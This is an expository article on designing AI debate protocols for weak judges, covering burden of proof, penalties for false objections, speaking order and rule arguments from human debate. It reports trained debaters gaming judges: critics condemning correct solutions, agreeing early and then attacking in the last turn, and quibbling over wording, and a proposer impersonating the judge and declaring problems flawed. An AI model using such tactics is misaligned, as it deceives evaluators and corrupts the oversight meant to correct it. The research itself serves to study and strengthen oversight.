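In the code and logic experiments, debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. Weaker judges checked less when they had a critic. In a review of gpt-oss-20B's correct verdicts on code, the judge had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. It tended instead to summarise the critic's speech and treat it as testimony. Elasky and colleagues describe this as a capability threshold that varies by subject, but with so few pairings of critic and judge, it remains a hypothesis.

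A judge can also be too strong to benefit much from debate. When the researchers gave the code debates from the larger Qwen pairing to a judge as strong as the debaters, debate's advantage over consultancy fell from 14 points to 3.3, because the new judge needed less help.

Even judges above the threshold relied on the critic. Qwen3.5-35B's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of that drop, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that judges often accept the critic's view without checking it. The critic's failure to object can also mislead judges. In one pilot debate about a problem on sharing candy among 25 students, the proposer answered 300, which differed from the official answer, and the critic praised the derivation.

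*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the paper behind the post, also contains an accidental test of burden-of-proof instructions. The researchers instructed the code judges to reject a program only for a concrete input on which it failed, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. The prompt also included instructions to work through an example and to treat the proposer's defence as biased. In debates where both debaters considered the program correct but the judge changed its verdict to "incorrect" after the later speeches, the researchers found that the judge tended to invent a failing input itself, often with arithmetic mistakes.

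Removing all four instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's consultancy score from 0.692 to 0.774 and barely changed its debate score. The same change lowered gpt-oss-20B's debate score from 0.787 to 0.732, partly because more of its verdicts were in an unusable format. These results don't isolate the effect of the default, but they suggest a safer version of the rule, in which the judge may count only failing inputs that the critic has submitted and a program has run.

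### Dividing the burden

Rules can split the burden of proof between the debaters. The proposer has to defend a step only after the critic has made a specific objection to it and given a reason. Vague doubts then don't help the critic, and the proposer can't leave a challenged step undefended just because the solution contains 200 others.

Requiring a critic to locate the flaw gives the judge something definite to check. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes errors in a solution and another checks each one separately. With this check, a multi-agent debate system caught 80.8% of wrong solutions without rejecting any correct ones, compared with 71.2% with voting. For another verifier, PFBV, the check caught 92.6% and voting caught none. Allowing 5% wrong rejections narrowed the gaps to 84.6% against 78.8% for the debate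 system and 94.4% against 89.6% for PFBV.

Even when a critic points to a specific failure, it may not show that the answer is wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that 57% of the tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used programming benchmark, had at least one flaw in their instructions or tests. One task asked for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends, but its test expected nine days for 1 to 10 January instead of ten. A correct program would fail that test, and a critic could truthfully report the failure.

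A judge can be required to give reasons only for negative verdicts. In *OmniVerifier-M1* (2026), a model that checks images must explain each rejection, and a second model scores whether the explanation identifies a real problem. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) explains that the reasons need their own score because a model rewarded only for grading a flawed proof correctly could invent flaws and still receive full reward. *CAPE* (2025) reports that checking each alleged issue cut invented ones from 19% to 4%.

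*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) compares a model's criticisms with those of human experts and awards 1, 0.75, 0.5 or 0 points, taking into account both overlooked errors and false accusations. Complaints about anything after the first fatal error don't count as false accusations. This exception makes sense for debate too, because it's hard to call a step right or wrong when it rests on a false result. But a debate about an unsolved problem has no expert annotations, so the judge has to decide which objections fail.

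### Charging for refuted objections

If failed objections carry no penalty, a critic has an incentive to keep raising them. Suppose the critic gains one point for each objection the judge accepts and incurs a penalty for each one the judge considers refuted. As in the earlier examples, the judge accepts 80% of genuine flaws and 10% of false objections.

| Charge for a refuted objection | Success rate needed to break even | How likely the flaw must be genuine |
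|---|---|---|
| 1/9 of a point | 10% | 0% |
| 1/4 of a point | 20% | 14% |
| 1 point | 50% | 57% |
| 4 points | 80% | 100% |

A quarter-point penalty makes bluffing lose points on average but still lets the critic raise a suspicion that is probably mistaken. With a four-point penalty, even a critic who is certain of a flaw only breaks even on average, because the judge misses one real flaw in five.

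In many debates, a single accepted objection wins and further ones add nothing. A small penalty for each refuted objection then limits the number of bluffs but doesn't prevent them. If each bluff has an independent 10% chance of success and the penalty is 5% of the value of winning, the critic does best by making eight bluffs. The eighth raises the critic's chance of winning by 4.8 percentage points and adds an average penalty of 4.5% of the value of winning. A ninth would add the same average penalty but raise the chance of winning by only 4.3 points.

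A penalty for each objection encourages critics to merge several complaints into one, so it needs the same limits on length and content as a cap on the number of arguments. The judge should ignore vague objections, because they are hard to refute and critics would otherwise prefer them to specific ones that might be penalized. If the proposer gains what the critic loses, the proposer can benefit from writing correct steps that look wrong.

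Elasky and colleagues plan to test a related reward in training. When the debaters disagree, one gains points and the other loses them. When they agree, both score zero if they are right and lose points if they are wrong. A critic facing a correct answer could then concede without losing points, while a bluff with a 10% chance of success would lose points on average. This might keep critics from learning to fault correct answers, as they do when only winning is rewarded. It could also make critics too agreeable, especially if the judge shares their mistakes and never penalises them.

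### Which mistake costs more?

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* argues that wrong acceptances are worse in training than wrong rejections, because they teach a model that flawed reasoning is good enough, while wrong rejections only withhold a reward. This is a reason to put the burden of proof on the proposer if wrong rejections are spread evenly across correct answers. If the judge accepts 70% of a model's correct answers and 10% of its wrong ones, the model still has a strong incentive to be correct.

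Wrong rejections do more damage when they mostly affect one kind of answer. Suppose critics can easily raise doubts about an unusual but correct method, so the judge accepts it only 30% of the time, while accepting a familiar but wrong method 40% of the time. Training would then favour the wrong method. Developers should therefore compare acceptance rates for different kinds of solutions, since an overall rate can hide this problem.

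When someone is checking finished work, the better default also depends on how often the work is wrong. If 950 of 1,000 answers are correct and the error rates are those without flooding in the table of defaults, rejecting when unsure produces 285 wrong rejections and 5 wrong acceptances. Accepting when unsure produces 95 wrong rejections and 20 wrong acceptances. Rejecting when unsure therefore avoids 15 wrong acceptances but adds 190 wrong rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong acceptance is at least about 13 times as bad as a wrong rejection. That may be true of a change to a hospital's dosing software, but probably not of a draft that someone will edit anyway. If only half the answers were correct, rejecting when unsure would be better even if both mistakes were equally bad.

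A checker can also send the case to a person instead of giving a verdict. In the same example, with 950 correct answers, about 205 of the 1,000 cases would need review. If debaters are still being rewarded, this option gives them a new reason to flood, because a side that expects to lose can confuse the judge and hope the reviewer rules in its favor. The developer can reduce that incentive by withholding any reward until the reviewer has decided and penalizing debaters for claims the reviewer finds false.

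## Who should speak last, and may late speeches add new arguments?

If a debater saves a new objection for the final speech, the opponent has no turn left to answer it, even with a perfect reply. A critic who speaks last can therefore flood a debate with only a few new points.

Waiting until the proposer can't reply helps false objections far more than genuine ones. Suppose the judge accepts a false objection 30% of the time when nobody answers it, but only 5% of the time after a rebuttal. For a genuine objection, the figures are 80% and 75%, since a rebuttal can't do much about a real flaw. If the judge's errors are independent, five false objections defeat a correct answer 23% of the time when the proposer can reply and 83% of the time when it can't. A critic who reports a genuine flaw early reduces the chance that the judge accepts it by only five percentage points.

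### Does the last speaker really have an advantage?

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues noted that when debaters take turns, the second can rebut the first's closing argument, but the first can't rebut the second's. With three turns each, the second debater can answer three speeches and the first only two. Many researchers avoid this imbalance by having both sides write at the same time, so neither sees the other's speech until the next round. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters this way in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024).

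Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, compared the two arrangements. Four language models debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. When the debaters took turns, the second speaker won far more often than chance would explain in five of the six pairings. In the sixth, OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in 76% of debates, and this mismatch in ability may have hidden the effect of order. The questions had no correct answers, so these results can't show whether speaking last helps wrong answers more than right ones.

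The human judges in Liu and colleagues' detective experiment seemed to favour the first speaker instead. They picked the real culprit 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. In debates the researchers did not manipulate, the figures were 75% and 32%. The closing rebuttals could not introduce new evidence, which may have reduced the advantage of speaking last. But the experiment used only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the culprit's accuser may have gone first in the easier stories.

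Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, worked out mathematically when speaking order matters. In their model, debaters take turns revealing true facts to a judge who will consider only a limited number. If the facts are independent pieces of evidence, like the pros and cons of a car, order makes no difference, because each debater reveals their strongest facts and the judge adds them up.

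The order of speeches matters when one fact changes the meaning of another. For example, a debate might be about whether the number of switches turned on in a long row is odd or even. The switches are usually off, but this time they are all on. Whenever a debater reveals another switch that is on, the judge assumes the unrevealed ones are off and changes its answer. The judge is confident after every speech, and the last speaker wins.

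Another of their examples is closer to flooding. A question has a possible but unlikely complication, and an equally unlikely fact that would resolve it. When the dishonest debater reveals the complication, the judge abandons the right answer, and the honest debater has to use a turn to reveal the fact that resolves it. In a harder version, explaining away one complication takes several turns. If the dishonest debater reveals a complication in the final turn, the judge never hears the explanation.

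Kovařík and Carey suggest treating a large effect of speaking order as a warning sign. If reversing the order moves the judge's estimate from 30% to 70%, at least one of those estimates must be wrong by at least 20 points, whatever the truth is, so developers can run this test on questions that nobody knows the answer to. A small effect is less informative, because a judge can make the same mistake in both orders.

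### How policy debate limits late arguments

*Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026 by a former policy debater, recommends that AI researchers borrow the speech order of American policy debate. Each of the four speakers gives an opening speech, called a constructive, and later a rebuttal. Speakers may introduce arguments in constructives, but in rebuttals they may only develop arguments already in the debate. The high school format runs as follows, with three minutes of cross-examination after each constructive:

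| Speech | Side | Minutes | New arguments allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First constructive | Affirmative | 8 | Yes |
| First constructive | Negative | 8 | Yes |
| Second constructive | Affirmative | 8 | Yes |
| Second constructive | Negative | 8 | Yes |
| First rebuttal | Negative | 5 | No |
| First rebuttal | Affirmative | 5 | No |
| Second rebuttal | Negative | 5 | No |
| Second rebuttal | Affirmative | 5 | No |

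Each side speaks for 26 minutes. The affirmative, which bears the burden of proof, speaks first and last, and the negative gives two speeches in a row in the middle to make this possible. The affirmative can't use its last speech to introduce a surprise argument, because judges know to ignore new points.

Banning new arguments in late speeches moves flooding to an earlier speech. The negative's last chance to add arguments is its second constructive, which lasts eight minutes and can fit 24 points at 20 seconds each. The affirmative's next speech is a five-minute rebuttal, with time for 15 answers at the same pace. Nine points go unanswered even if the affirmative ignores everything in the negative's rebuttal. The ban therefore works only if the opponent has enough time to answer the last speech that may contain new arguments.

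Judges also have to decide what counts as new. A critic might first write that step 4 looks doubtful, and explain only in the final turn that step 4 divides by zero. If the vague remark allows the critic to add the explanation later, critics will open every debate by calling every step doubtful. A judge can prevent this by accepting a late explanation only when the original objection stated what was wrong.

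### A critic that agreed first and attacked later

The forum post responded to a training experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues also discuss. Copies of the model Qwen3-30B proposed and criticised solutions to competition mathematics problems, and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B judged them. The two-turn debates ended with the critique, while the four-turn debates continued with a reply from the proposer and a final response from the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained one proposer on the judge's verdicts without a critic and another on the true answers.

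Proposals became more accurate in every run. With the Llama judge, both debate formats did better than training without a critic and worse than training on true answers. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the four-turn format, the judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after about 50 training steps.

The critics had learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. In the four-turn format, the critic first agreed that the solution seemed correct, which left the proposer with nothing to rebut, and then declared it wrong in the final turn. When Qwen3-30B itself served as judge, it also rejected correct solutions more often as training went on, but the change was slower and smaller.

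The proposer could still learn from such a judge as long as it accepted correct solutions more often than wrong ones. But if a judge accepts 15% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a developer who uses it to check finished work would reject 85% of the correct solutions.

Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic was rewarded only for getting solutions rejected, not for honesty, and it always spoke last. Every debate run had both features, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The published results also come from a single random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the comparison without a critic.

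Giving a critic the last word doesn't always make the judge less reliable. Kenton and colleagues' standard debate also ended with a critique, and their critic was also rewarded only for rejections, yet the judge stayed about as reliable throughout training. Their judge was more capable than Wells and colleagues' judge, and they limited critiques to 150 words, while Wells and colleagues allowed up to 768 tokens, or more than 500 words. Another difference, according to Kenton and colleagues, is that Qwen3-30B could already solve most of the problems before training. They think this led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning.

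### Does it help to give the proposer a reply?

Gould, Martin and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) tested formats with and without a final rebuttal from the proposer. They generated many texts and selected the ones that did best with the judge, a method called best-of-N, instead of training models. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This came to more than 52,000 texts and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each debate, and the probability it gave to the answer "yes" was the score.

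A best-of-ten proposer draws ten solutions at random from the pool of 50 and submits the one with the highest score. It submits the top-ranked solution 18% of the time (1 − 0.98^10), compared with 2% for a proposer that picks at random. A best-of-ten critic chooses the critique that gives the solution its lowest score. The researchers first calculated how each solution would fare against such a critic, then let the proposer choose on that basis, and finally checked how often the chosen solution was correct. This method let them strengthen one debater while leaving the other unchanged.

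The study used 28 questions from programming, the ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles, and formal proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. The researchers picked questions that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes solved, but in no more than 60% of attempts.

Without a critic, choosing the judge's favorite solutions raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 percentage points but lowered it on programming. Adding a critic prevented the drop in programming. Adding a rebuttal from the proposer raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where the proposer also won more often. The proposer may have been persuading the judge to accept broken proofs. Software can check a Lean proof, but many other tasks have no such checker, and there a persuasive last word from the proposer could do harm that nobody notices. The rebuttal's benefit may also depend on the judge,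 since Kenton and colleagues saw a benefit only with their weakened judge.

More rounds also mean more text, which might have helped by itself. To test this, the researchers gave a proposer without a critic extra room to think, equal to the length of the longest debate. It still did worse than debate on programming and puzzles, but on formal proofs the extra thinking helped more than debate did.

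Choosing the best of ten critiques instead of a random one made almost no difference to overall accuracy. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where the stronger critiques gave an input on which the program failed. It hurt accuracy on one question, because even the strongest critic couldn't find such an input. The estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small overall benefit.

A follow-up analysis posted in the comments separated two uses of extra critiques. Averaging the judge's score over several critiques considerably improved the choice of solution, while looking for the most damaging critique added little in most settings. This suggests that a developer could use many objections without making any single transcript too long to assess, by having the judge read each critique in a separate debate and averaging the verdicts.

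These results don't show that training a critic is safe. Best-of-ten selection can only choose among critiques the model already writes fairly often, so it would probably never discover the tactic of agreeing first and attacking later. The results also don't show that training the critic is unnecessary, since a fixed critic didn't help in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs.

The critics also had no private space for reasoning, so they searched for flaws in front of the judge. They often raised and withdrew several objections before reaching a real one, by which time the judge had reason to distrust them. In effect, honest critics were flooding the judge by accident. Private reasoning would let them discard false starts before the judge saw them.

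### Closing the last-turn loophole

Wells and colleagues suggest having both debaters write their final statements simultaneously, so the critic would no longer be the only side with a turn its opponent can't answer. Developers could also swap the order in which the judge reads the statements, as Carro and colleagues did in their simultaneous debates. They couldn't swap the order when debaters took turns, because each speech replied to the one before.

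But simultaneous statements give both sides a turn that nobody can answer. Ethan Elasky, a former Lincoln-Douglas debater who now studies AI debate, warned in a reply to the forum post that both sides might save their arguments for the end. The critic would probably gain more from this, because one late accusation can lead the judge to reject a correct proof, while a proposer whose proof is already complete has little to add.

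Elasky therefore recommends combining simultaneous speeches with a duty to raise each objection at the first chance. Each side must present its whole case in its first speech, and may add an argument later only in direct response to something new from the opponent. So a critic can't wait until the last speech to claim that the whole argument fails at a step they could have challenged in the first critique. Elasky also mentions letting a debater give up some reward in exchange for another round, to answer a last-minute falsehood.

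A simpler rule would stop the trick that Wells and colleagues observed. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critic records whether it agrees or disagrees before the speeches begin and can't switch sides afterwards. Software can enforce this without understanding the arguments. The rule wouldn't stop a critic that disagrees from the start but holds back its accusations.

Requiring critics to object early has a drawback, because a critic may not find a real flaw until late in the debate. Suppose each debate has one objection, accepted at the rates given at the start of this section. If critics can wait until nobody can reply, wrong answers lose 80% of the time and correct ones 30%, a difference of 50 percentage points. If critics have to object early and the proposer can reply, wrong answers lose 75% of the time and correct ones 5%, a difference of 70 points, provided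 that the critic always finds the flaw in time. If the critic finds the flaw in time for only a share *s* of wrong answers and bluffs on the rest, the difference is 70*s* points. Requiring early objections therefore improves the judge's verdicts if *s* is above about 71%.

When a missed flaw would be dangerous, as in a final check of safety-critical software, a developer could allow a late objection and give the proposer an extra turn to answer it. The critic would then gain nothing by waiting, and the judge would still hear about the flaw. Extra turns would need a limit, or a critic could prolong the debate with one late objection after another.

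The simplest fix is to tell the judge to ignore late points, but none of these experiments tested it. Harsh language in the last turn swayed the Llama judge, which would still have to read that language before disregarding it. A developer could instead remove late points before the judge sees them. For example, the critic could number its objections in the first critique and attach one of those numbers to every paragraph of its closing statement. Software would delete any paragraph without a valid number, and a separate model would check that the remaining paragraphs developed the objections they cited. Training would still reward a critic for putting new accusations under old numbers, so the checking model would need regular testing.

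### Would borrowed rules survive heavy training?

David Africa, who won a major international tournament in parliamentary debate and later judged its final, doubted in the same discussion that human formats offer much guidance. Africa thought they were more useful for showing how debate fails. Human debaters learn to speak very fast or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it, and AI debaters under much stronger pressure could produce debates that look nothing like human ones. Africa also argued that extra roles and rules make a debate harder to analyse mathematically and may weaken the benefits of training a model against itself.

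Elasky largely agreed, saying that competitive pressure has reduced policy and Lincoln-Douglas debate to games with few fixed rules: two sides, set speech lengths, and an announced topic that the debaters often don't discuss. The original poster replied that researchers should at least measure the policy format against a simpler one.

The objection is a persuasive warning against copying a whole format, but it applies less to the timing rules. Most of the rules that survived on Elasky's list can be enforced with a clock or a label. In AI debate, software can fix the order of speeches, hide each closing statement from the other side and hold the critic to its first position. A critic can't argue its way around these rules, however long it trains. The ban on new arguments is more vulnerable because somebody has to decide what is new.

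Elasky raises a different problem with requiring a complete case in the first speech. Debaters could no longer explore only the disputed part of a very large argument, so debate could handle only questions whose whole argument fits into one speech that the judge can check. For larger questions, the first chance to object has to mean the first turn after the opponent makes a claim. In that case, Elasky suggests requiring each new argument to address the most recent claim directly, so that a debater can't use the last turn to reopen something the other side said much earlier.

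## What happens when debaters argue about the rules themselves?

A rule against late arguments helps only if the judge applies it, and in the most competitive American formats debaters can try to persuade the judge to apply a different one. These rule arguments are about how the debate should be conducted or judged, not about the question under debate. Judges who accept them usually settle them before considering anything else.

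The oldest kind of argument about the rules is topicality, in which the negative argues that the affirmative's case falls outside the announced topic. Suppose the topic is energy conservation, and the affirmative proposes signing a climate treaty and raising science funding in general. The negative can object that most of the new funding has nothing to do with conservation, and that nobody can prepare for a topic without limits.

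In a theory argument, a debater accuses the opponent of unfair conduct and asks the judge to decide the round on that accusation. Some debaters also propose rules in an opening speech, before anyone has broken them. Debate Hotline, which shares preparation material with newcomers to fast Lincoln-Douglas debate, has ready-made answers to one such rule, which would require the judge to decide the round after a particular speech and ignore the rest.

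A kritik (German for "critique") attacks an assumption behind the question or the opponent's arguments, including arguments about the rules. Some college debaters used to argue that a judge had no jurisdiction to vote for an off-topic case. In the 2001–02 season, when the topic concerned Native Americans, many opponents replied that thinking in terms of jurisdiction had destroyed Native American culture, and the jurisdiction argument largely fell out of use.

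### The parts of a theory argument

A theory argument consists of a proposed rule, an alleged breach, reasons for the rule, and a penalty. Debate Hotline's file contains two that a student can read out almost unchanged:

| Part | Citing sources aloud | Leaving the opponent a way to win |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Debaters must say the author's name and the year when they present evidence | Debaters must leave the opponent some way to win |
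| Breach | The opponent didn't | A blank for the student to fill in |
| Reasons | The league's manual requires it, and uncredited evidence is plagiarism | Debaters would otherwise look for arguments that nobody can answer, and the two sides would never engage |
| Penalty | The opponent loses the round | The opponent loses the round |

Both arguments end with the same stock lines, that the judge should pick the best available rule and should not hold a failed accusation against the accuser. Both also use the same justification, an appeal to the league's preset rules, although the argument about leaving a way to win doesn't cite any. Elsewhere in the file, an appeal to the official rules is dismissed on the grounds that no one follows them.

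Rule arguments suit flooding because they take seconds to read and can decide the round if the opponent drops them. They also tend to need separate answers, since a defence of one's citations is no help against a complaint about something else. Debate Hotline's file has individual replies to four paradoxes and to seven arguments connected with trivialism, the thesis that every statement is true. (If every statement is true, so is the one under debate.)

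Such tricks work only if the judge accepts a certain view of what the ballot is for. A judge who is testing whether the topic statement is literally true might decide the round on an unanswered paradox, but one who is comparing the consequences of acting on the statement with those of not acting on it has little reason to. The file recommends arguing that the judge should make this comparison, partly because nobody can weigh two conceded tricks against each other. It also offers one general reply to all paradoxes, so a well-prepared opponent can sometimes answer several at once.

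### A round decided by one sentence

In a hypothetical Lincoln-Douglas round, two students debate whether cities should make buses free. Between two points about traffic in a six-minute speech, the affirmative says, "If the negative defends more than one alternative policy it should lose, because I get four minutes to answer seven." This takes about eight seconds and includes a rule, a reason for it and a penalty for breaking it. The negative has not yet broken the rule but will do so later in the round.

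The negative uses its seven minutes well. It argues that free buses mostly attract people who would have walked, and it defends two alternatives, more frequent buses and cheaper fares for the poor. It says nothing about the planted sentence.

The affirmative now needs perhaps 20 seconds to point out that the rule went unanswered, that the negative defended two policies, and that the stated penalty is a loss. When the negative objects in its next speech that the rule is silly, a judge who counts dropped arguments as conceded will reject the objection as too late. The affirmative then wins the round even if it lost every argument about buses.

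Weighing a dropped point by the reason given for it helps less here than with ordinary points. The sentence gives a true reason, since the speeches are unequal. And because the penalty is losing the whole round, the judge never weighs the negative's better arguments about buses. The judge also has to ask whether the reason justifies the penalty. Four minutes against seven might justify ignoring the second alternative, but it hardly shows that the negative deserves to lose.

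Ten planted sentences, each stating a rule, would take the affirmative 80 seconds. If the negative has an independent 5% chance of overlooking each one, it misses at least one in about 40% of rounds, and loses if it has broken a rule it missed. Answering all ten at ten seconds each would use 100 seconds of its seven minutes. In a written debate between AI systems, nobody mishears a sentence, but a proposer with 100 words for its rebuttal may have to choose between answering planted rules and defending its mathematics.

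### The case for allowing rule arguments

Debaters invent unfair tactics faster than organisers can ban them. Debate Hotline's argument about citations is aimed at a debater who says that some number of dictionaries define a word a certain way, then puts all the definitions in a document's footnotes. This is a kind of flooding, because the opponent has to deal with material that nobody read aloud. If judges refused to hear complaints about conduct, a debater would risk nothing by doing this.

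Topicality has a similar defence, since without it an affirmative could surprise an opponent who had prepared for the topic by arguing an easy, unrelated case. Some questions also deserve a kritik. Whether viruses are alive may depend entirely on how one defines life, and debaters arguing over which of two drugs a hospital should buy may overlook that neither works.

When debaters can argue about the rules, hardly anything stays settled. In the discussion of *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, Ethan Elasky remarked that the most competitive formats have kept almost no fixed rules, though Elasky found policy debate more fun and engaging than debate before lay judges. Students may well learn a lot from arguing about what a fair debate is, but those arguments don't help a developer who wants to know whether a proof is correct.

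### Three ways to filter them

Judges disagree about how good the accused debater's conduct has to be. In the bus debate, the negative might reply that two alternatives are fair. Under the standard called competing interpretations, the judge compares a limit of one alternative with a limit of two, and the negative loses if the affirmative's rule is even slightly better. Under reasonability, the negative is not penalized if two is a reasonable number.

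Judging by competing interpretations encourages accusations, because a debater can nearly always think of a slightly better rule than the one the opponent followed. Reasonability does invite the judge to intervene, as Debate Hotline complains, but choosing the best of several improvised rules also takes a good deal of personal judgement, and the consequences for the loser are worse.

The penalty matters at least as much. Suppose two debaters are evenly matched, and an unfair argument raises its user's chance of winning from 50% to 70% unless the opponent gets it thrown out, which happens half the time. If the judge merely ignores the argument, the user wins 60% of rounds and should keep trying it. If the judge awards the round to the opponent, the user wins only 35%. (With topicality the choice often disappears, because ignoring an off-topic case leaves the affirmative with nothing.)

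But the harsher penalty also rewards false accusations. If the judge upholds one false accusation in ten, and an upheld accusation wins the round, a debater who would otherwise win half of rounds wins 55% by making a single false accusation in each. Making ten raises that to about 83%, if the judge's errors are independent.

Counting a failed accusation against the accuser removes the incentive to make many weak ones. Debaters call this a reverse voting issue. If one failed accusation loses the round, an evenly matched debater should accuse only when the judge is more likely than not to agree, and a debater who bluffs ten times will almost certainly lose. The usual objection is that debaters are expected to obey the rules and shouldn't win a round for doing so. In practice, the rule will also discourage a debater with a 40% chance of proving a real breach from raising it, and others will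 invite accusations by doing something that looks like a breach with a good defence prepared. A smaller penalty, like those for refuted objections in debates about proofs, would deter mass accusation while still letting debaters raise an honest suspicion.

### Model debaters and the terms of the debate

Language models trained against a judge have also started to argue about the terms of the debate. The proposer that Kenton and colleagues trained without a critic impersonated the judge and learned to declare problems flawed. With the weakened judge, some solutions included a claim that the judge was convinced.

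The proposer's prompt included a statement that all the questions were solvable. The judge's instructions did not, so the judge had no fixed rule for dismissing the complaint.

Even in training with a critic, the proposer occasionally called a problem flawed. The critic learned to quibble about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. These quibbles rarely won a majority of the judge's eight votes but sometimes earned part of the reward. A critic facing a correct solution gets 0.125 for one stray vote and probably nothing if it concedes, which may be enough to sustain the quibbling. If the critic were rewarded only for winning a majority, most of these quibbles would earn nothing, but the reward would no longer distinguish a narrow win from a clear one.

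Critics also raised the standard of proof. Kenton and colleagues' judge was supposed to consider only whether the final answer was correct, but complaints about skipped steps persuaded it. The critic that learned to condemn every solution when the judge was a Llama model did so partly by demanding a complete proof.

In one debate with the weakened judge, the critic told the judge to concentrate on a calculus step that the proposer had got right. One of the experiment's prompts encourages this by telling a critic that can't find an error to direct the judge to the part most worth checking. The proposer defended the step in its rebuttal, and the judge reached the right verdict.

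None of these tactics is a full theory argument, which would propose a new rule and a penalty for breaking it. Under the judge's prompt, the verdict depended solely on the proposer's original answer, so such an argument probably could have done little to change it.

### True claims that mislead

Barnes and Christiano found a case where debaters need to be able to challenge more than individual facts. In their format, each round ends with the choice of one claim to dispute, so a debater could mislead the judge by making only true claims.

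Suppose a debater argues that drug A is more dangerous than drug B because 20 people taking A had strokes last year and only 10 taking B did. Both figures are right, but 100,000 people take A and 1,000 take B, so the stroke rate is 0.02% for A and 1% for B. An honest opponent who has to dispute one of the two figures will lose.

Barnes and Christiano therefore added to every round the question of which answer is better, given the questions and answers in that round. The honest debater can dispute the answer to this question and explain that the numbers of strokes mean little without the numbers of patients.

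The added question also helps a dishonest debater who can't find a false claim. Every argument leaves something out, so the debater can always dispute whether it supports its conclusion. That dispute will produce further claims, followed by the same question, and a debater who chose it every time could keep the debate away from anything the judge can check. Barnes and Christiano discourage stalling by deducting a little from debaters' scores when they choose where the debate goes next. A judge could also require anyone who uses the question to name the missing fact and say how it changes the conclusion, and reject objections that say only that the argument is incomplete. In the example of the two drugs, the missing fact is the number of patients, which the debaters can settle in the next round.

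### A neutral person to settle what the question means

The physics puzzles in these experiments were sometimes so ambiguous that even the debaters weren't sure which answer was correct. Barnes and Christiano didn't want debates about definitions, which they saw mostly as a by-product of their set-up, and they doubted that even a long explanation of each puzzle would remove all the ambiguity. So they let debaters ask a "question-definer" what a puzzle meant, and the question-definer's answers were final.

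The question-definer sees only these questions, not the debate, and doesn't know the puzzle's answer. They know about as much physics as the judge and can read other puzzles from the same collection to see which simplifications are normal.

A question-definer who hasn't seen the debate can't take sides, but also can't tell when a request for clarification is a trap. In a puzzle about a floating iceberg with air trapped inside, a debater might ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The request sounds harmless, but the answer may decide whether a later claim about how much water the iceberg displaces is true. A debater who has worked this out can word the request to get the answer they want. They could also send fifty requests and quote only the three rulings that help them.

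A developer could allow each side two or three requests for clarification, have the question-definer answer them before the arguments begin, and show every answer to both sides. The question-definer should be free to reply that the puzzle doesn't include the requested detail. Outside an experiment, the person who asked the question can often fill this role.

The question-definer can't repair a question that contains a false assumption. For example, someone can explain exactly what they mean by "the safer of the two drugs", but if both are too dangerous to use, the explanation doesn't correct the assumption that one of them is safe enough.

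### Rules the debaters can't touch

Designers can also fix the rules in advance instead of letting debaters contest them. Carro and colleagues did this to stop debaters from exploiting ambiguous wording. Each debater had to keep to one general stance throughout, because the researchers feared that two models trained to be truthful would otherwise drift towards the same position in different words. For example, a debater defending the false claim that American policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s was mere exploratory research had to argue as though such aircraft had never existed. In a tournament, a debater would have had to accuse the opponent of changing stance and then persuade the judge that this is unfair.

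The judge's prompt can also set the judging criteria in advance. The prompt in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) ranks them by importance, starting with the points on which the two sides directly disagree, and forbids the judge from placing a higher burden of proof on one side. A debater then gains little by proposing a different order. An equal burden isn't always right, though, because one side's point may be much easier to prove.

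Fixed rules can also have loopholes. Kenton and colleagues' judge had to mark a solution as incorrect if it relied on an advanced theorem without proving it, and could decide for itself which theorems were advanced. The rule makes sense because a proposer might cite theorems that don't exist, but a critic could use it to defeat a correct answer by persuading the judge that an ordinary theorem is advanced. That would in effect be a theory argument, with loss of the round as the penalty. This isn't among the main tactics that the researchers saw their critics learn, and a list of permitted theorems would mostly prevent it.

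Their prompts also told the proposer not to announce the outcome or recommend a winner in its rebuttal, but the prompt for the original solution, where the impersonation appeared, had no such ban. A ban might not have been enough anyway, since critics in the same experiment learned to ignore their instruction. It would be safer for a separate model to remove any sentence about how to judge before the judge reads the text, though training would then reward debaters for disguising such sentences as mathematics.

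AI training can also score argument and conduct separately, whereas a tournament ballot combines them in a single decision. Kenton and colleagues enforced their word limits this way, subtracting reward from a debater that wrote too much and leaving the judge's verdict alone. A proposer that won six of eight votes with an overlong rebuttal might score 0.75 minus a penalty of 0.1. Awarding the debate to the critic instead would have taught the proposer that its answer was wrong.

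Debaters could complain without flooding the judge if their complaints went to a referee that has no part in the verdict and deducts a little reward for each complaint it rejects. The developer could read the successful complaints and change the rules between training runs, since debaters under pressure to win will probably find loopholes sooner than the people who wrote the rules.

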